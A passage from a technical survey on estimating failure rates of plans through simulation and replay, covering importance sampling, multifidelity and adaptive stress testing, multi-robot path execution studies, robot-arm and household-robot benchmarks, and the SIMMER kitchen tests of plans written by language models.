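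Drawing half of the runs from the ordinary distribution prevents such jumps by capping every weight at 2, but it doesn't make the fog appear any sooner.

Long plans make the weights harder to control, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If a disturbance has a 1% chance at each of 50 steps and the engineer raises this to 10%, a run without disturbances has a weight of 117, and a run with five disturbances, the average number, has 0.0007. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, argue that existing methods don't scale to systems that make long series of decisions. They propose an adaptive method in which the test distribution depends on the run's current state.

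Subset simulation is another way to reach rare failures in stages. For a van that has to catch a ferry, the engineer could first estimate how often it arrives with less than 15 minutes to spare, then what fraction of those runs have less than ten, and so on until the van is late. If one run in ten meets each stage's threshold, four stages reach a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. The program starts each new stage from the runs that came closest to failure and makes small random changes to their conditions. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that practitioners who test self-driving cars already use similar techniques and see scenarios with many variables as a key limitation.

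### Letting a fast simulator choose the slow runs

The ideal test distribution would contain only the conditions under which the plan fails, in proportion to their real probabilities. Constructing it requires already knowing the failure probability, but a fast simulator can be used to approximate it. In the method described in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026), the engineer runs the fast simulator many times, fits a distribution to the conditions that led to failure, and draws the conditions for the slow simulator from that distribution.

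A run counts as a failure only if it fails in the slow simulator. If the fast simulator mispredicts where failures occur, the estimate becomes noisier but remains right on average, as long as every condition that can occur has some chance of being drawn. When that chance is tiny, as in the fog example, any single estimate can still be far off.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) aims to use hundreds of slow runs instead of the typical thousands. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a confidence guarantee that holds for a limited number of weighted runs.

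A fast simulator can also correct for luck in the sample, using a method called control variates. The engineer runs both simulators under the same small set of conditions, and the fast one under many more. The estimate is

slow rate (small set) + b × [fast rate (large set) − fast rate (small set)],

where each rate is the share of runs that fail and b is a chosen coefficient. If the small set happened to contain unusually easy conditions, the fast simulator will probably fail less often on it than on the large set, and the term in brackets raises the estimate.

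Whether this is worth doing depends on the fast simulator's cost and on how closely the two simulators' verdicts are correlated. If a fast run costs a fraction c of a slow one and the correlation is ρ, a formula in Chaudhuri and Willcox's review gives the squared error, relative to spending the same budget on slow runs alone, as

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√c)².

If the fast simulator is 100 times faster and its correlation with the slow one is 0.9, combining their runs cuts the variance of the estimated failure rate to 0.28 of what slow runs alone would give in the same computing time. Matching that precision with slow runs alone would take more than three times as many of them as that time allows. If the fast simulator is only four times faster, the correlation has to exceed 0.8 before combining runs helps at all. The correlation has to be measured between pass-or-fail verdicts, because two simulators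 can predict similar arrival times on most days and still disagree about which days are failures.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Many test programs search for failures directly, without weighting the runs. They choose each run based on the results of earlier ones, and they usually have no record of how probable each choice was, q(x), which is needed to calculate a weight. As with AIProbe's evenly spread tests, the share of runs that fail is not a failure rate, in this case because it depends on how good the search is.

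Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a test program can almost always cause a collision in traffic, for example by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. Such a crash reveals little about the car under test, so the search should prefer failures that need less unusual circumstances.

The search program controls the disturbances at each step, such as a pedestrian's movements or the noise in a sensor. It learns by trial and error to maximize a score. Each disturbance adds the logarithm of its probability to the score, so unlikely disturbances lower the score more, and a run that ends without a failure receives a very large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the best score is the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

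Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. When they couldn't see the simulator's internal state, they could still run the search by controlling only its random seeds. They also built a version that looks for situations where a new system fails and an older one does not. An engineer could use the same idea to find the most likely conditions under which a revised plan fails but the original succeeds.

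A plan's failure rate can be much higher than the probability of its most likely failure. A plan might have one failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a thousand others with a probability of 1 in 50,000 each. The search would report the first, but the others together make up 2% of runs. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) therefore uses a learned search of this kind to inform the test distribution for importance sampling, so that the results can be weighted to estimate the failure rate.

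Learning by trial and error takes many runs, which is a problem when the simulator is slow. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first searched for a failure in a fast simulator and then adapted it to a slow one. In the slow simulator, the search started ten steps before the end of the failed run and learned to cause a failure from that point. Each time it succeeded, it moved the starting point back four steps, until it could produce the failure from the beginning. If it moved back five times in a row without finding a failure, it discarded the original failure as a false alarm from the fast simulator.

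In the main scenario, a car approaches a crossing as a pedestrian steps out. In one test, only the slow simulator modelled the car's laser sensor in detail. A direct search in that simulator took 135,000 steps to find a failure, while the new method took 6,330 slow steps after 100,000 steps in the fast simulator. In another test, the simulators differed only in the length of their time steps. The direct search took 44,800 slow steps, and the new method took 19,760 slow steps and 25,600 fast ones. The new method's total was slightly higher, so it saves time only if fast steps are quicker to run, as they often are. On DriveSim, a detailed simulator from the chip company Nvidia, 4,060 steps took ten hours. At that speed, 135,000 steps would take about two weeks.

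Koren and colleagues warn that the slow simulator may contain failures with no close equivalent in the fast one, and that starting the search from the fast simulator's failures can make these harder to find. They consider this acceptable when the goal is to find an instructive failure, but they think it could be a critical flaw when estimating the total failure probability.

More recent work applies adaptive stress testing to larger systems. Sitorus and colleagues tested a ship's collision-avoidance system in a simulation built from separate models, some of whose internal states were hidden. To compensate for the hidden states, their search program kept information from earlier observations. It remained effective after they replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version.

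### Finding failures and measuring their rate together

Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo, a self-driving car company, combined the search for failures with importance sampling in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024). They tested their method on 44,911 short recordings of real driving, each with 32 simulated continuations. They set the threshold for a near-accident so that exactly 1% of the recordings met it.

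One program predicts how close each recording comes to a collision and how uncertain that prediction is. It then evaluates the recordings that should most reduce uncertainty about the overall rate, which tend to resemble many other recordings but few that it has already tested. It can run a full evaluation with 32 continuations or a faster one with five. After using as much computation as 50 full evaluations, it used its predictions to draw about 2,250 recordings for importance sampling. On average, these included 51% of all near-accidents, compared with 5% for random selection.

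The estimated rate was also more precise, with a variance about 16 times smaller than that of the baseline the paper calls Monte Carlo. But that baseline drew recordings according to random scores, and its variance is about three times what ordinary random sampling of the same size should give. Compared with ordinary sampling, the reduction in variance is closer to fivefold.

The method needs a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the time to collision or the minutes left before a ferry departs. If a plan's failure check returns only pass or fail, nothing guides the program towards failures until it finds one. Subset simulation has the same limitation.

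Other programs choose the level of detail for each test. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, describes one that selects both a driving scenario and how many times per second the simulator updates its world. In early trials, the search relied too heavily on results from less detailed runs and settled on misleading scenarios, so the researchers made it run a share of the tests in full detail. The method was up to 16.8% more efficient than a similar search that always used full detail.

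### Predicting when the detail will matter

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) divides the testing of self-driving software between two simulators. It is based on the idea that a slow run is worthwhile only if it would change the verdict, so it predicts whether the two simulators will agree rather than how the car will behave.

SimFusion uses a classifier to decide whether to run each scenario in a fast or a slow simulator. To train it, the researchers ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and labelled each pair of runs by whether they agreed about the car failing. The classifier takes a description of a scenario, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross, and estimates the probability that the simulators agree. SimFusion uses the fast simulator if this probability is above 0.8, and the slow one otherwise.

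The search starts with a varied set of scenarios, runs each in the simulator that the classifier selects, and measures how close the car came to failing. It then combines and slightly changes the most dangerous scenarios to produce the next set, and repeats this until time runs out. Finally, the researchers rerun the failures from the fast simulator in the slow one and count only those that recur.

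The tests covered two driving programs, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. Autoware Mini faced a crossing pedestrian in one scenario and a car cutting in front of it in another, while FrenetiX had to change lanes on a motorway. The fast simulators supplied simplified motion or the true positions of obstacles instead of simulated sensor readings, which made them 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed ones.

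The simulators agreed on 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, although figures in a footnote imply that these two numbers are swapped. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of cases, so nearly all the agreement was on passes. Sorokin and colleagues write that the fast simulators missed failures more often than they reported false ones, but the precision and recall in the same footnote imply that false failures were about two to three times as common as missed ones. It is therefore unclear from the paired runs which error is more frequent.

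With so few shared failures, the correlation between the verdicts must have been low in either case. Control variates would not have helped, because at these speeds they need a correlation of at least 0.8.

SimFusion found an average of 156 confirmed failures per search, 2.1 times as many as a search that used only the slow simulator, and it made 31% fewer slow runs. The reduction in slow runs is probably overstated. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion's six searches produced 1,481 confirmed failures from 1,447 slow runs, which is possible only if the count of slow runs leaves out those that confirmed failures from the fast simulator.

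The preparation also takes time. For the pedestrian scenario, the paired runs took 7.4 hours, and each search took three hours. Spread over six searches, the preparation raises the time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with about 142 seconds for the slow simulator alone. With only one search, the time per confirmed failure would have been about 152 seconds, and SimFusion would have had no advantage.

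Most of SimFusion's gain came from mixing the two simulators, and less came from the classifier that chooses between them. SimFusion found 17% more failures than a version that chose the simulator at random when testing Autoware Mini, and 22% more when testing FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, that works out to about 36 failures per search with random choice, compared with 44 for SimFusion and 16 for the slow simulator alone.

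Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the slow one. The fast simulator had missed failures in 20% of the sampled tests for the pedestrian scenario and 16% for FrenetiX. This is roughly what a threshold of 0.8 should allow, since it accepts scenarios with up to a 20% predicted chance that the simulators disagree. A higher threshold would miss fewer failures but send more tests to the slow simulator.

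The share of tests that fail during a search depends on the search method, so it doesn't measure how often the driving software would fail in general. In the pedestrian scenario, for example, the same driving software failed 20% of tests when the search used only the slow simulator, 55% when the search used a model to predict how close the car would come to failing, and 60% with SimFusion.

The number of failures can be misleading, because a search may find the same one repeatedly. The search with the predictive model found 164 failures, compared with 76 for the slow simulator alone. But when the researchers grouped similar failures, the search with the predictive model had found only 11% of the groups, compared with 60% for the slow simulator and 94% for SimFusion.

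### Dividing the work for a fixed plan

SimFusion tests driving software that reacts to its surroundings, not fixed plans. Its paired runs, classifier and choice of simulator still work for a fixed plan if the search varies only the conditions. *MultiDrive* (2025), which SimFusion used to transfer the FrenetiX scenarios between simulators, has already revealed differences between the motion a planner output and the motion a detailed simulator produced.

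For the vaccine delivery, a fast simulator might include traffic but not the temperature of the crate. On the 200 recorded mornings, it would agree with the slow simulator 190 times and wrongly pass the plan on the ten hot mornings. A classifier that always predicted that the two simulators agree would be right 95% of the time and miss every spoiled crate. The engineer should therefore judge a classifier by the failures it misses, and include the temperature in its input.

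The preparation work is a bigger obstacle for plans than for driving software, because a company tests the same software many times but may use a delivery plan only once. The same paired runs would have to cover many plans, so the classifier would also need inputs describing how the plans differ, such as the length of the ferry crossing. Otherwise, an engineer might trust it on a long crossing because the two simulators' results had matched on short ones.

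To estimate a plan's failure rate in this way, the engineer has to recheck a random sample of the runs that passed in the fast simulator. For example, the engineer could run 10,000 randomly drawn conditions in the fast simulator, then rerun 690 of them in the slow one: all 200 that failed or looked doubtful, and a random 490 of the other 9,800. In the estimate, each of the 200 counts once and each of the 490 counts 20 times, which is importance sampling. At 30 seconds each, the 690 slow runs take just under six hours, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000.

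If 40 of the 200 fail and none of the 490 do, the estimated failure rate is 0.4%. But by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the passes could be missed failures, so the true rate could be as high as about 1%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the passes, so any further slow runs should test more of them rather than look for more failures like the 40 already known.

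## What have replays shown about plans for robots?

What a replay reveals about a robot's plan depends partly on the software that carries out the plan. Warehouse robots usually wait when something goes wrong, so flaws in their plans tend to cause delays. A robot arm can't get past an obstacle by waiting, so if its plan ignores the obstacle, the arm stops there. Household robots often carry out every planned action and still leave part of the job undone.

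### Many robots on one floor

Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) is the problem of planning routes for many robots at once. Most MAPF planners divide the floor into a grid and time into equal steps. In each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Two robots may not occupy the same cell or swap cells in one step. The planner tries to minimise the sum of costs, which is the total number of steps the robots need to reach their goals.

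This planning model leaves out turning, acceleration and delays. Suppose a robot drives at up to 0.5 metres per second, speeds up and brakes at 0.4 metres per second squared, and turns on the spot at 30 degrees per second. It has to reach a point five metres ahead and five metres to the right. On a grid of one-metre cells, every shortest route takes ten steps, so a planner that only counts steps scores them all equally. But the robot needs about 26 seconds if it drives five metres, turns once and drives five more. If it turns after every cell, it needs about 60, because it stops nine times and each quarter turn takes three seconds.

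*Advancing MAPF Toward the Real World* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SMART, a simulator that executes robots' plans. It turns a grid map into a physical simulation in which each robot has its own motor controller and commands can arrive late. The researchers ran it with up to 2,000 robots, while earlier tests of this kind had used fewer than 100.

SMART stores the plan in an action dependency graph, which keeps the robots' routes and the order in which they pass through each cell, but not the planned times. If the plan sends robot A through a cell before robot B, SMART doesn't tell B to enter until A has reported leaving. If A is ten seconds late, B and the robots behind it may have to wait, so an error in the planning model shows up as a delay rather than a collision.

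The dependency graph can also block a move that is valid on the grid. Four robots in a square can all move one cell clockwise in the same step, since each cell becomes free just as the next robot arrives. Under the graph, each robot waits for the one ahead to leave, so none ever moves. SMART prevents this deadlock by adding a stopping place between neighbouring cells, which works if the robots are no wider than half a cell.

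### Better models or better plans?

In *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the same group used SMART to study which properties of a plan matter when robots carry it out. The simulated robots had the speeds in the example above. The researchers ran plans on six maps, including a warehouse, a maze and an empty floor, and measured the average time a robot took to complete its path.

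Plans with a lower sum of costs generally ran faster, but plans with the same sum could take noticeably different times. A formula that used only the sum of costs mispredicted the average execution time by 17.8%. Adding the number of turns reduced the error to 7.0%. Adding four more counts, such as how many pairs of robots had to pass each other in a set order, reduced it to 3.4%.

Including turns in the planning model cut average execution time by 27 to 33%. Adding limits on speed and acceleration cut it by a further 17 to 20%. If the second reduction applies to the time left after the first, the two together cut execution time by 39 to 46%.

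Some planners with cruder models found optimal plans, meaning the best possible plans by their own model's measure. Plans from more accurate models still ran faster, even when they weren't optimal. If planning time is short, an engineer may therefore gain more by improving the model than by searching longer for the best plan in a crude one. The gain depends on the floor, though. In the warehouse, modeling speed and acceleration helped little once the model included turns. Yan and colleagues suspect this is because the robots' paths there shared fewer cells.

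Planners also handle fewer robots when they use more accurate models. When the model included turns, the largest number of robots the planner could find a plan for fell by up to 40%. On a crowded floor, the planner may find a plan only with a less accurate model. The average execution times leave out cases where the planner found no plan within its 60-second limit, since there was nothing to time.

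The researchers also tried adding fixed slack to the plan, so that robots could run a few steps late without colliding. The amount of slack made little difference when there were few robots, but when there were many, the plans became slower and the planner solved fewer problems. A likely reason is that the dependency graph already prevents the collisions that slack protects against, while the slack keeps other robots out of cells they could have used.

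All these figures measure delay, and none shows how often the robots would have collided if they had followed the plan's timing instead of the dependency graph.

### New goals while the robots are moving

A warehouse robot usually gets a new goal as soon as it reaches its current one. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends SMART to cover this. In the extended simulator, LSMART, the planner works while the robots move and has to finish within a time limit. If it fails, a simpler rule takes over, such as telling every robot to wait. The researchers measured throughput, the number of goals the fleet reaches in a given time, with up to 2,000 simulated robots.

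When every planner finished in time, those that accounted for turns had higher throughput. Optimal planners did about as well as fast, suboptimal ones. As the fleet grew, planners that were more accurate or optimal became more likely to run out of time. This was especially clear in the warehouse and on a map of connected rooms.

Replanning more often raised throughput on two of the maps when they were crowded, but it did not consistently help in the connected rooms or with fewer robots. A new plan has to start from where each robot will be when the plan is ready, and LSMART's estimates never exactly matched the robots' actual progress. Frequent replanning can therefore add timing errors as well as correct them. So replanning has limits even when a mistake, unlike spoiled vaccine, can be reversed.

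The best schedule also depended on the size of the fleet. Small fleets had the highest throughput when they planned often and only a short way ahead, which matches earlier tests on about 50 robots. Large fleets did better when they planned less often and further ahead, so an engineer who tested only a small fleet would have chosen the wrong setting for a large one.

### Predicting the result of a replay

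A planner could avoid some of this delay by replaying each candidate plan before choosing one. But one SMART run with 300 robots in a large warehouse takes about 27 seconds. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on 28,177 replayed plans to predict when each action would finish. A prediction for the same warehouse takes 0.3 seconds. The network's average error was 2 to 6%, including on two maps that were not in its training data.

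Their planner uses these predictions to compare routes, and a second program then uses them to decide which robot should go first where paths cross. In a test with 200 robots on an empty floor, each with a deadline, 69% were late when the planner chose routes by the sum of costs, compared with 42% when both programs used the predictions. In a warehouse, the share of late robots fell from 25% to 13%. The researchers got these results by running the finished plans in SMART, so errors in the network's predictions couldn't make the plans look better than they were.

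Using the network for every candidate took too long with large fleets. With 300 robots, the planner considered so few candidates that its plans were slower on most maps than those chosen by the sum of costs. It did better when it used the network only if the sum of costs didn't clearly favour one plan.

Yan and colleagues also tested the method on seven small wheeled robots, on a floor of four by six cells. Averaged over ten problems per layout, the robots' total execution time fell from 111.9 to 94.8 seconds (15.3%) on an open floor, and from 207.4 to 193.2 seconds (6.8%) in a layout with narrow passages. With narrow passages, the times had a spread of about 70 seconds, five times the gain. The gain may be more consistent than this suggests, because each method was tested on the same ten problems, but the averages alone aren't enough to tell.

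Before these tests, the researchers retrained the network on 80 runs of the real robots. Its predictions for 20 more runs were still off by 9.3% on average. They attribute this error partly to variation between the robots and partly to the small number of real runs.

### Robots that keep to a timetable

The dependency graph is safe but slow, because a robot has to brake before a cell if the robot ahead hasn't yet reported leaving it, even when the cell will be empty in time. *WinkTPG* (Yan, Smith and Li, 2026) plans the speeds of all the robots together, so a robot can keep moving if the cell is scheduled to be free when it arrives. In simulations where every robot kept exactly to its timetable, this improved the paper's measure of lost time by up to 51.7% compared with the dependency graph.

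If a robot runs late, however, the next one may now arrive too early, so timing errors can again cause collisions. The planner therefore adds a safety margin based on the expected variation in timing. Slack is necessary here, although it seemed to have only drawbacks under the dependency graph.

In a detailed physics simulation, the robots' arrival times were off by about 0.25 seconds on average, half the time they need to cross a cell at full speed. Larger margins increased the share of runs in which all the robots reached their goals without colliding or passing in the wrong order, but also made the runs longer. The planner started from the same kind of grid plan as in the SMART studies, but these results concern whether the robots could carry out the plans as well as how much they were delayed.

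The team then tested five plans on six real robots, using several margin sizes. Every run succeeded once the margin was large enough. But with a uniform prior, five successes in five runs show with 95% confidence only that such plans succeed more than about 61% of the time.

### Cylinders a few millimetres out of place

A robot arm's plan can fail because the arm can't reach the object it is supposed to pick up. In *REAP*, Swoboda and Geffner (2026) simulated an arm that has to take one cylinder from a crowded table. The planning model divides the table into 70 cells, each four centimetres wide. It records which cylinder is in which cell and what the gripper holds, and it allows an empty gripper to pick up any cylinder on the table. But a motion planner, which looks for a way to move the arm without hitting anything, found that 80% of the actions allowed at the start were impossible, typically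 because another cylinder was in the way.

REAP learns from the motion planner which actions to try first. Its first choice at the start of the test problems was impossible 1.7% of the time. It solved 95.9% of the 300 problems. The motion planner still checked every action before it became part of a plan.

Swoboda and Geffner then ran checked plans with three kinds of disturbance: the robot sometimes misreading whether a cell was occupied, sometimes failing to grasp a cylinder, and putting cylinders down slightly off centre ("placement drift"). The robot could replan once if it observed something unexpected. The ranges below cover two versions of REAP and, for the first two disturbances, several error rates.

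| Disturbance | Runs finished without replanning | Success among runs that replanned |
|---|---|---|
| Misread cells (1 to 5% of cells) | 79 to 87% | 91 to 100% |
| Failed grasps (2 to 10% of grasps) | 75 to 90% | 85 to 100% |
| Placement drift of 2 mm | 82 to 85% | 55 to 60% |
| Placement drift of 5 mm | 72 to 73% | 15 to 19% |
| Placement drift of 10 mm | 51 to 52% | 7 to 8% |

After a failed grasp, the arm can try again. But a cylinder 5 millimetres off centre is still in the same cell, so the planner cannot distinguish this table from one where every cylinder is in its proper place. Its new plan often fails for the same reason as the old one. The scrolling game that Lehmann and colleagues described has the same problem.

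A better search wouldn't prevent the harm from drift. Without disturbances, the version of REAP that can go back and try other actions solved about eight percentage points more problems than the version that commits to its first choices, but drift harmed both about equally. Swoboda and Geffner conclude that either the planning model needs exact positions or the motion planner should check actions against the positions the robot observes.

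The table probably understates the effect of drift on longer plans. In 122 of the 300 test problems, the arm can take the target straight away without putting anything down, so drift can't affect the result. If the disturbance test used the same mix of problems, at most about a fifth of the plans that first had to move another cylinder finished without replanning when drift was 10 millimetres.

The test with misread cells, though, was easier than it sounds. If the robot misreads each of the 70 cells 1% of the time, about half of its views of the table contain an error. Yet at that error rate, at least 83% of runs finished without replanning, so most of the errors can't have mattered to the plan.

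### Household tasks left unfinished

A robot can also fail by never attempting part of its task. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) tested three planners on seven tasks in simulated homes. One task was to turn off the bedroom lights and bring a full jug of water to the living room. The researchers varied what the robot remembered about the home and whether objects were hidden, missing or replaced by substitutes. All 1,350 runs were closed-loop replays.

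All three planners used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna and the same set of robot skills. ReAct chooses one action at a time. VLM-TAMP has the language model divide the task into subgoals, and a search program finds the actions for each. Tru-POMDP keeps a list of guesses about the goal and the locations of unseen objects, each with a probability. ReAct did best, completing the whole task in 45.3% of runs and meeting 71.7% of the individual requirements on average. VLM-TAMP completed 32% of tasks and Tru-POMDP 33%.

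Depending on the planner, the robot left out a required action in 20 to 33% of all runs, or in 36 to 48% of the runs that failed. For example, it left a lamp on or didn't clean a plate. These figures exclude actions that the robot attempted unsuccessfully, so the failures came from planning, not physics. VLM-TAMP sometimes stopped after carrying out the actions for its subgoals, even though the task was unfinished. In 35% of its runs, it found an object but never put it where the task required.

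Ranking the planners by rejected actions would have put ReAct, the best planner, last. ReAct tried an action before its requirements were met, such as picking up an object before going to it, in 46% of its runs, compared with 14% for VLM-TAMP. But ReAct can respond to the error message from a rejected action. The omitted actions, by contrast, are latent failures, and they were common even though the robot could replan.

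A robot's memory of the home is part of its planning model, but accurate memory didn't always improve scores in tests by Muriki and colleagues. They scored each run by the share of requirements the robot met, and lowered the score if it used more actions than a person had needed. ReAct averaged 0.71 with accurate memory and 0.52 with outdated memory. VLM-TAMP scored lower with accurate memory (0.37) than with outdated memory (0.43), as did Tru-POMDP (0.39 and 0.47). The researchers suggest that a robot may explore and learn something useful when it finds an object missing, but they haven't confirmed this. With 150 runs per condition, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

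The study did not separately examine failed grasps or positions the arm can't reach, so real robots might complete even fewer tasks. More detailed physics could expose those problems, but it wouldn't reveal that the robot missed a lamp. The benchmark detects such omissions by checking each requirement of the task. Before stopping, a robot could similarly check what it has observed against its original instructions.

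## What have replays shown about plans written by language models?

A language model can write a plan for almost any task, but the plan's steps may not fit together. Most replays of these plans use symbolic simulators, which track facts such as "the oven is on" but don't compute how objects move. These replays show that stronger models write far fewer plans that stop halfway, but have improved less at avoiding harm.

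### A kitchen that tracks contamination

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduces a simulated kitchen for finding latent failures. The kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, taken from recipes on two how-to websites. For each of 100 recipes, a language model receives the goal, the objects and the rules for each action, and writes the whole plan in advance. A recipe needs about 27 actions on average.

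A program called the executor then replays the plan open-loop. At each step it checks whether the action's requirements hold, records an immediate failure if they don't, and updates the kitchen. It also passes contamination from one object to another when they touch. After the last step, it checks the kitchen for contaminated, raw or unwashed food and for appliances that are still on.

Suppose a plan tells a robot to slice raw chicken on a cutting board, cook the chicken, slice salad vegetables on the same board and serve the meal. The executor accepts the vegetable-slicing step because the robot has a knife in its hand and the vegetables are on the board, as the step requires. But the raw chicken has contaminated the board, which now contaminates the vegetables. Only the final audit reports a failure, because the salad contains contaminated food that the robot never cooked. Lu and colleagues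 call the failure irreversible because washing the board at that point would not help.

If the executor required a clean board for slicing, it would also reject a plan that slices vegetables on the dirty board and then boils them, which SIMMER treats as safe. Whether slicing on the dirty board is a mistake depends on what happens to the vegetables later, so checking one step at a time can't settle it.

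| Model | Plans free of error (of 100) | Plans with an immediate failure | Plans with a latent failure | Plans with an irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 99 | 52 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 99 | 46 | 34 |

At most 17% of each model's plans were error-free, and 29 to 56% had latent failures. The test used 100 recipes, so the differences between the top three models in error-free plans could easily be due to chance.

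The executor continues after a failed step, and in the published algorithm it applies an action's effects even if the action's requirements don't hold. Some of the latent failures therefore occurred in plans that a real robot could not have finished. Looking only at plans without an immediate failure is fairer. The table implies that 81 of the 600 plans had no immediate failure, and that 38 of those 81 had a latent one. A replay that checked only requirements would have passed all 81, nearly half of them wrongly.

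Besides spreading contamination, the plans left out precautions that recipes rarely mention, and left ovens on and fridges open once the food was ready. The researchers decided what counts as a failure, and some of their rules are debatable. For example, SIMMER requires a robot to wash eggs before cracking them, which many cooks never do.

### Critique and foresight

Lu and colleagues tried two ways of improving the plans without giving the models access to the simulator. In self-critique, the model drafts a plan, then corrects it using a checklist of possible mistakes. In what the researchers call counterfactual foresight, the model must predict how each step will change the kitchen before adding it to the plan, and must revise the step if its requirements don't hold or it would create a hazard.

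| Model | Failures per plan, original prompt | Failures per plan, self-critique | Failures per plan, foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.86 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.47 | 3.01 | 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.53 | 6.76 | 5.30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.54 | 7.10 | 2.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 6.15 | 5.72 | 5.44 |

Self-critique helped GPT-5.4 and Claude a lot, but it increased the number of failures for Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. Lu and colleagues suspect that these three models don't reason well enough to review a whole plan reliably. The critique repaired some of Gemini's plans, raising the number without errors from 17 to 27, but it must have made others much worse, because irreversible failures rose from 0.24 to 0.66 per plan.

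Foresight reduced failures for all six models. GPT-5.4 wrote 54 error-free plans and Claude wrote 52. Claude's latent failures fell by 72% and its irreversible failures by 75%. In one of GPT-5.4's original plans, the robot handles raw bacon, then touches bread and cheese without washing its hands, and leaves the stove on. With foresight, the robot handles the bread and cheese first and turns off the stove before serving.

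The prompt may not explain all of the improvement in GPT-5.4 and Claude, because the researchers also raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high and switched on Claude's extended thinking in the foresight tests. Gemini and DeepSeek kept their original settings, and their latent failures fell by only 26%.

Further tests on GPT-5.4 suggest that the prompt's wording matters. Instructions only to keep track of the kitchen's state reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed at about 1.1. Instructions only to check for safety halved latent failures and barely changed immediate ones. If the improvement came only from more reasoning, both kinds of failure would probably have fallen in both tests.

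However, the foresight prompt names some of the hazards that the audit looks for, such as using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables. The self-critique checklist mentions washing hands and turning off the stove. The original prompt mentions none of these, so the gains may be smaller for hazards that nobody has thought to list.

Lu and colleagues also used ReAct to let GPT-5.4 watch the replay and revise its plan, but only 10% of the plans were free of error. Immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan because the executor reported each one and the model could respond. Latent failures, however, rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan. The executor gives no warning when food becomes contaminated, and the researchers think the extra actions during replanning created more opportunities for contamination.

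### Do unfamiliar commands explain the immediate failures?

SIMMER requires plans in a strict notation, with lines such as `[GRAB] <bowl> (1)`, so a model might understand a recipe and still write it down badly. *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) found a similar problem using almost the same notation for household tasks. When the older model GPT-4.1 Mini wrote whole plans at once, only 13% were executable and 10% reached the goal. When it chose one action at a time and saw the result, it reached the goal in 42% of tasks, though its safety score was still only 24%. The model could therefore use the notation fairly often, although the feedback may also have helped it correct its commands.

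A more direct test of how much models depend on familiar words is to replace those words with meaningless ones. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning problems in PDDL and checked the answers with VAL, a standard validator. They then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems with the original names and 231 with the random ones. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, and the older GPT-4.1 fell from 20 to none.

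Gemini often worked out which well-known puzzle lay behind the random names, which could have helped it, but this can't explain most of its success. It did so in only four of the eight kinds of problem, and its total fell by seven in those four and by seven in the other four.

Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models tested in SIMMER, also does well on problems with disguised names. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that the model, without help, solved about 97% of problems in four sets from the benchmark PlanBench, two of which disguise the names. Yet 66% of its SIMMER plans had an immediate failure. GPT-5.4 did much worse than Gemini on PlanBench without help.

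So unfamiliar notation probably explains only a small part of the immediate failures by the best models. The most common mistake in SIMMER was to ignore the robot's physical limits, for example by telling it to pick up an egg while it was still holding a bowl. To avoid this, a model has a lot to keep track of over 27 steps. Most of the models had little room to do so, because Lu and colleagues limited them to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of output. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 65,000 tokens for reasoning alone.

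To settle the question, someone would have to let models write the same recipes in ordinary language and translate the plans afterwards. Newer models might also do much better, but the SIMMER tests took place in March 2026 and there don't seem to be published results for later models.

### Plans that reach the goal and cause harm

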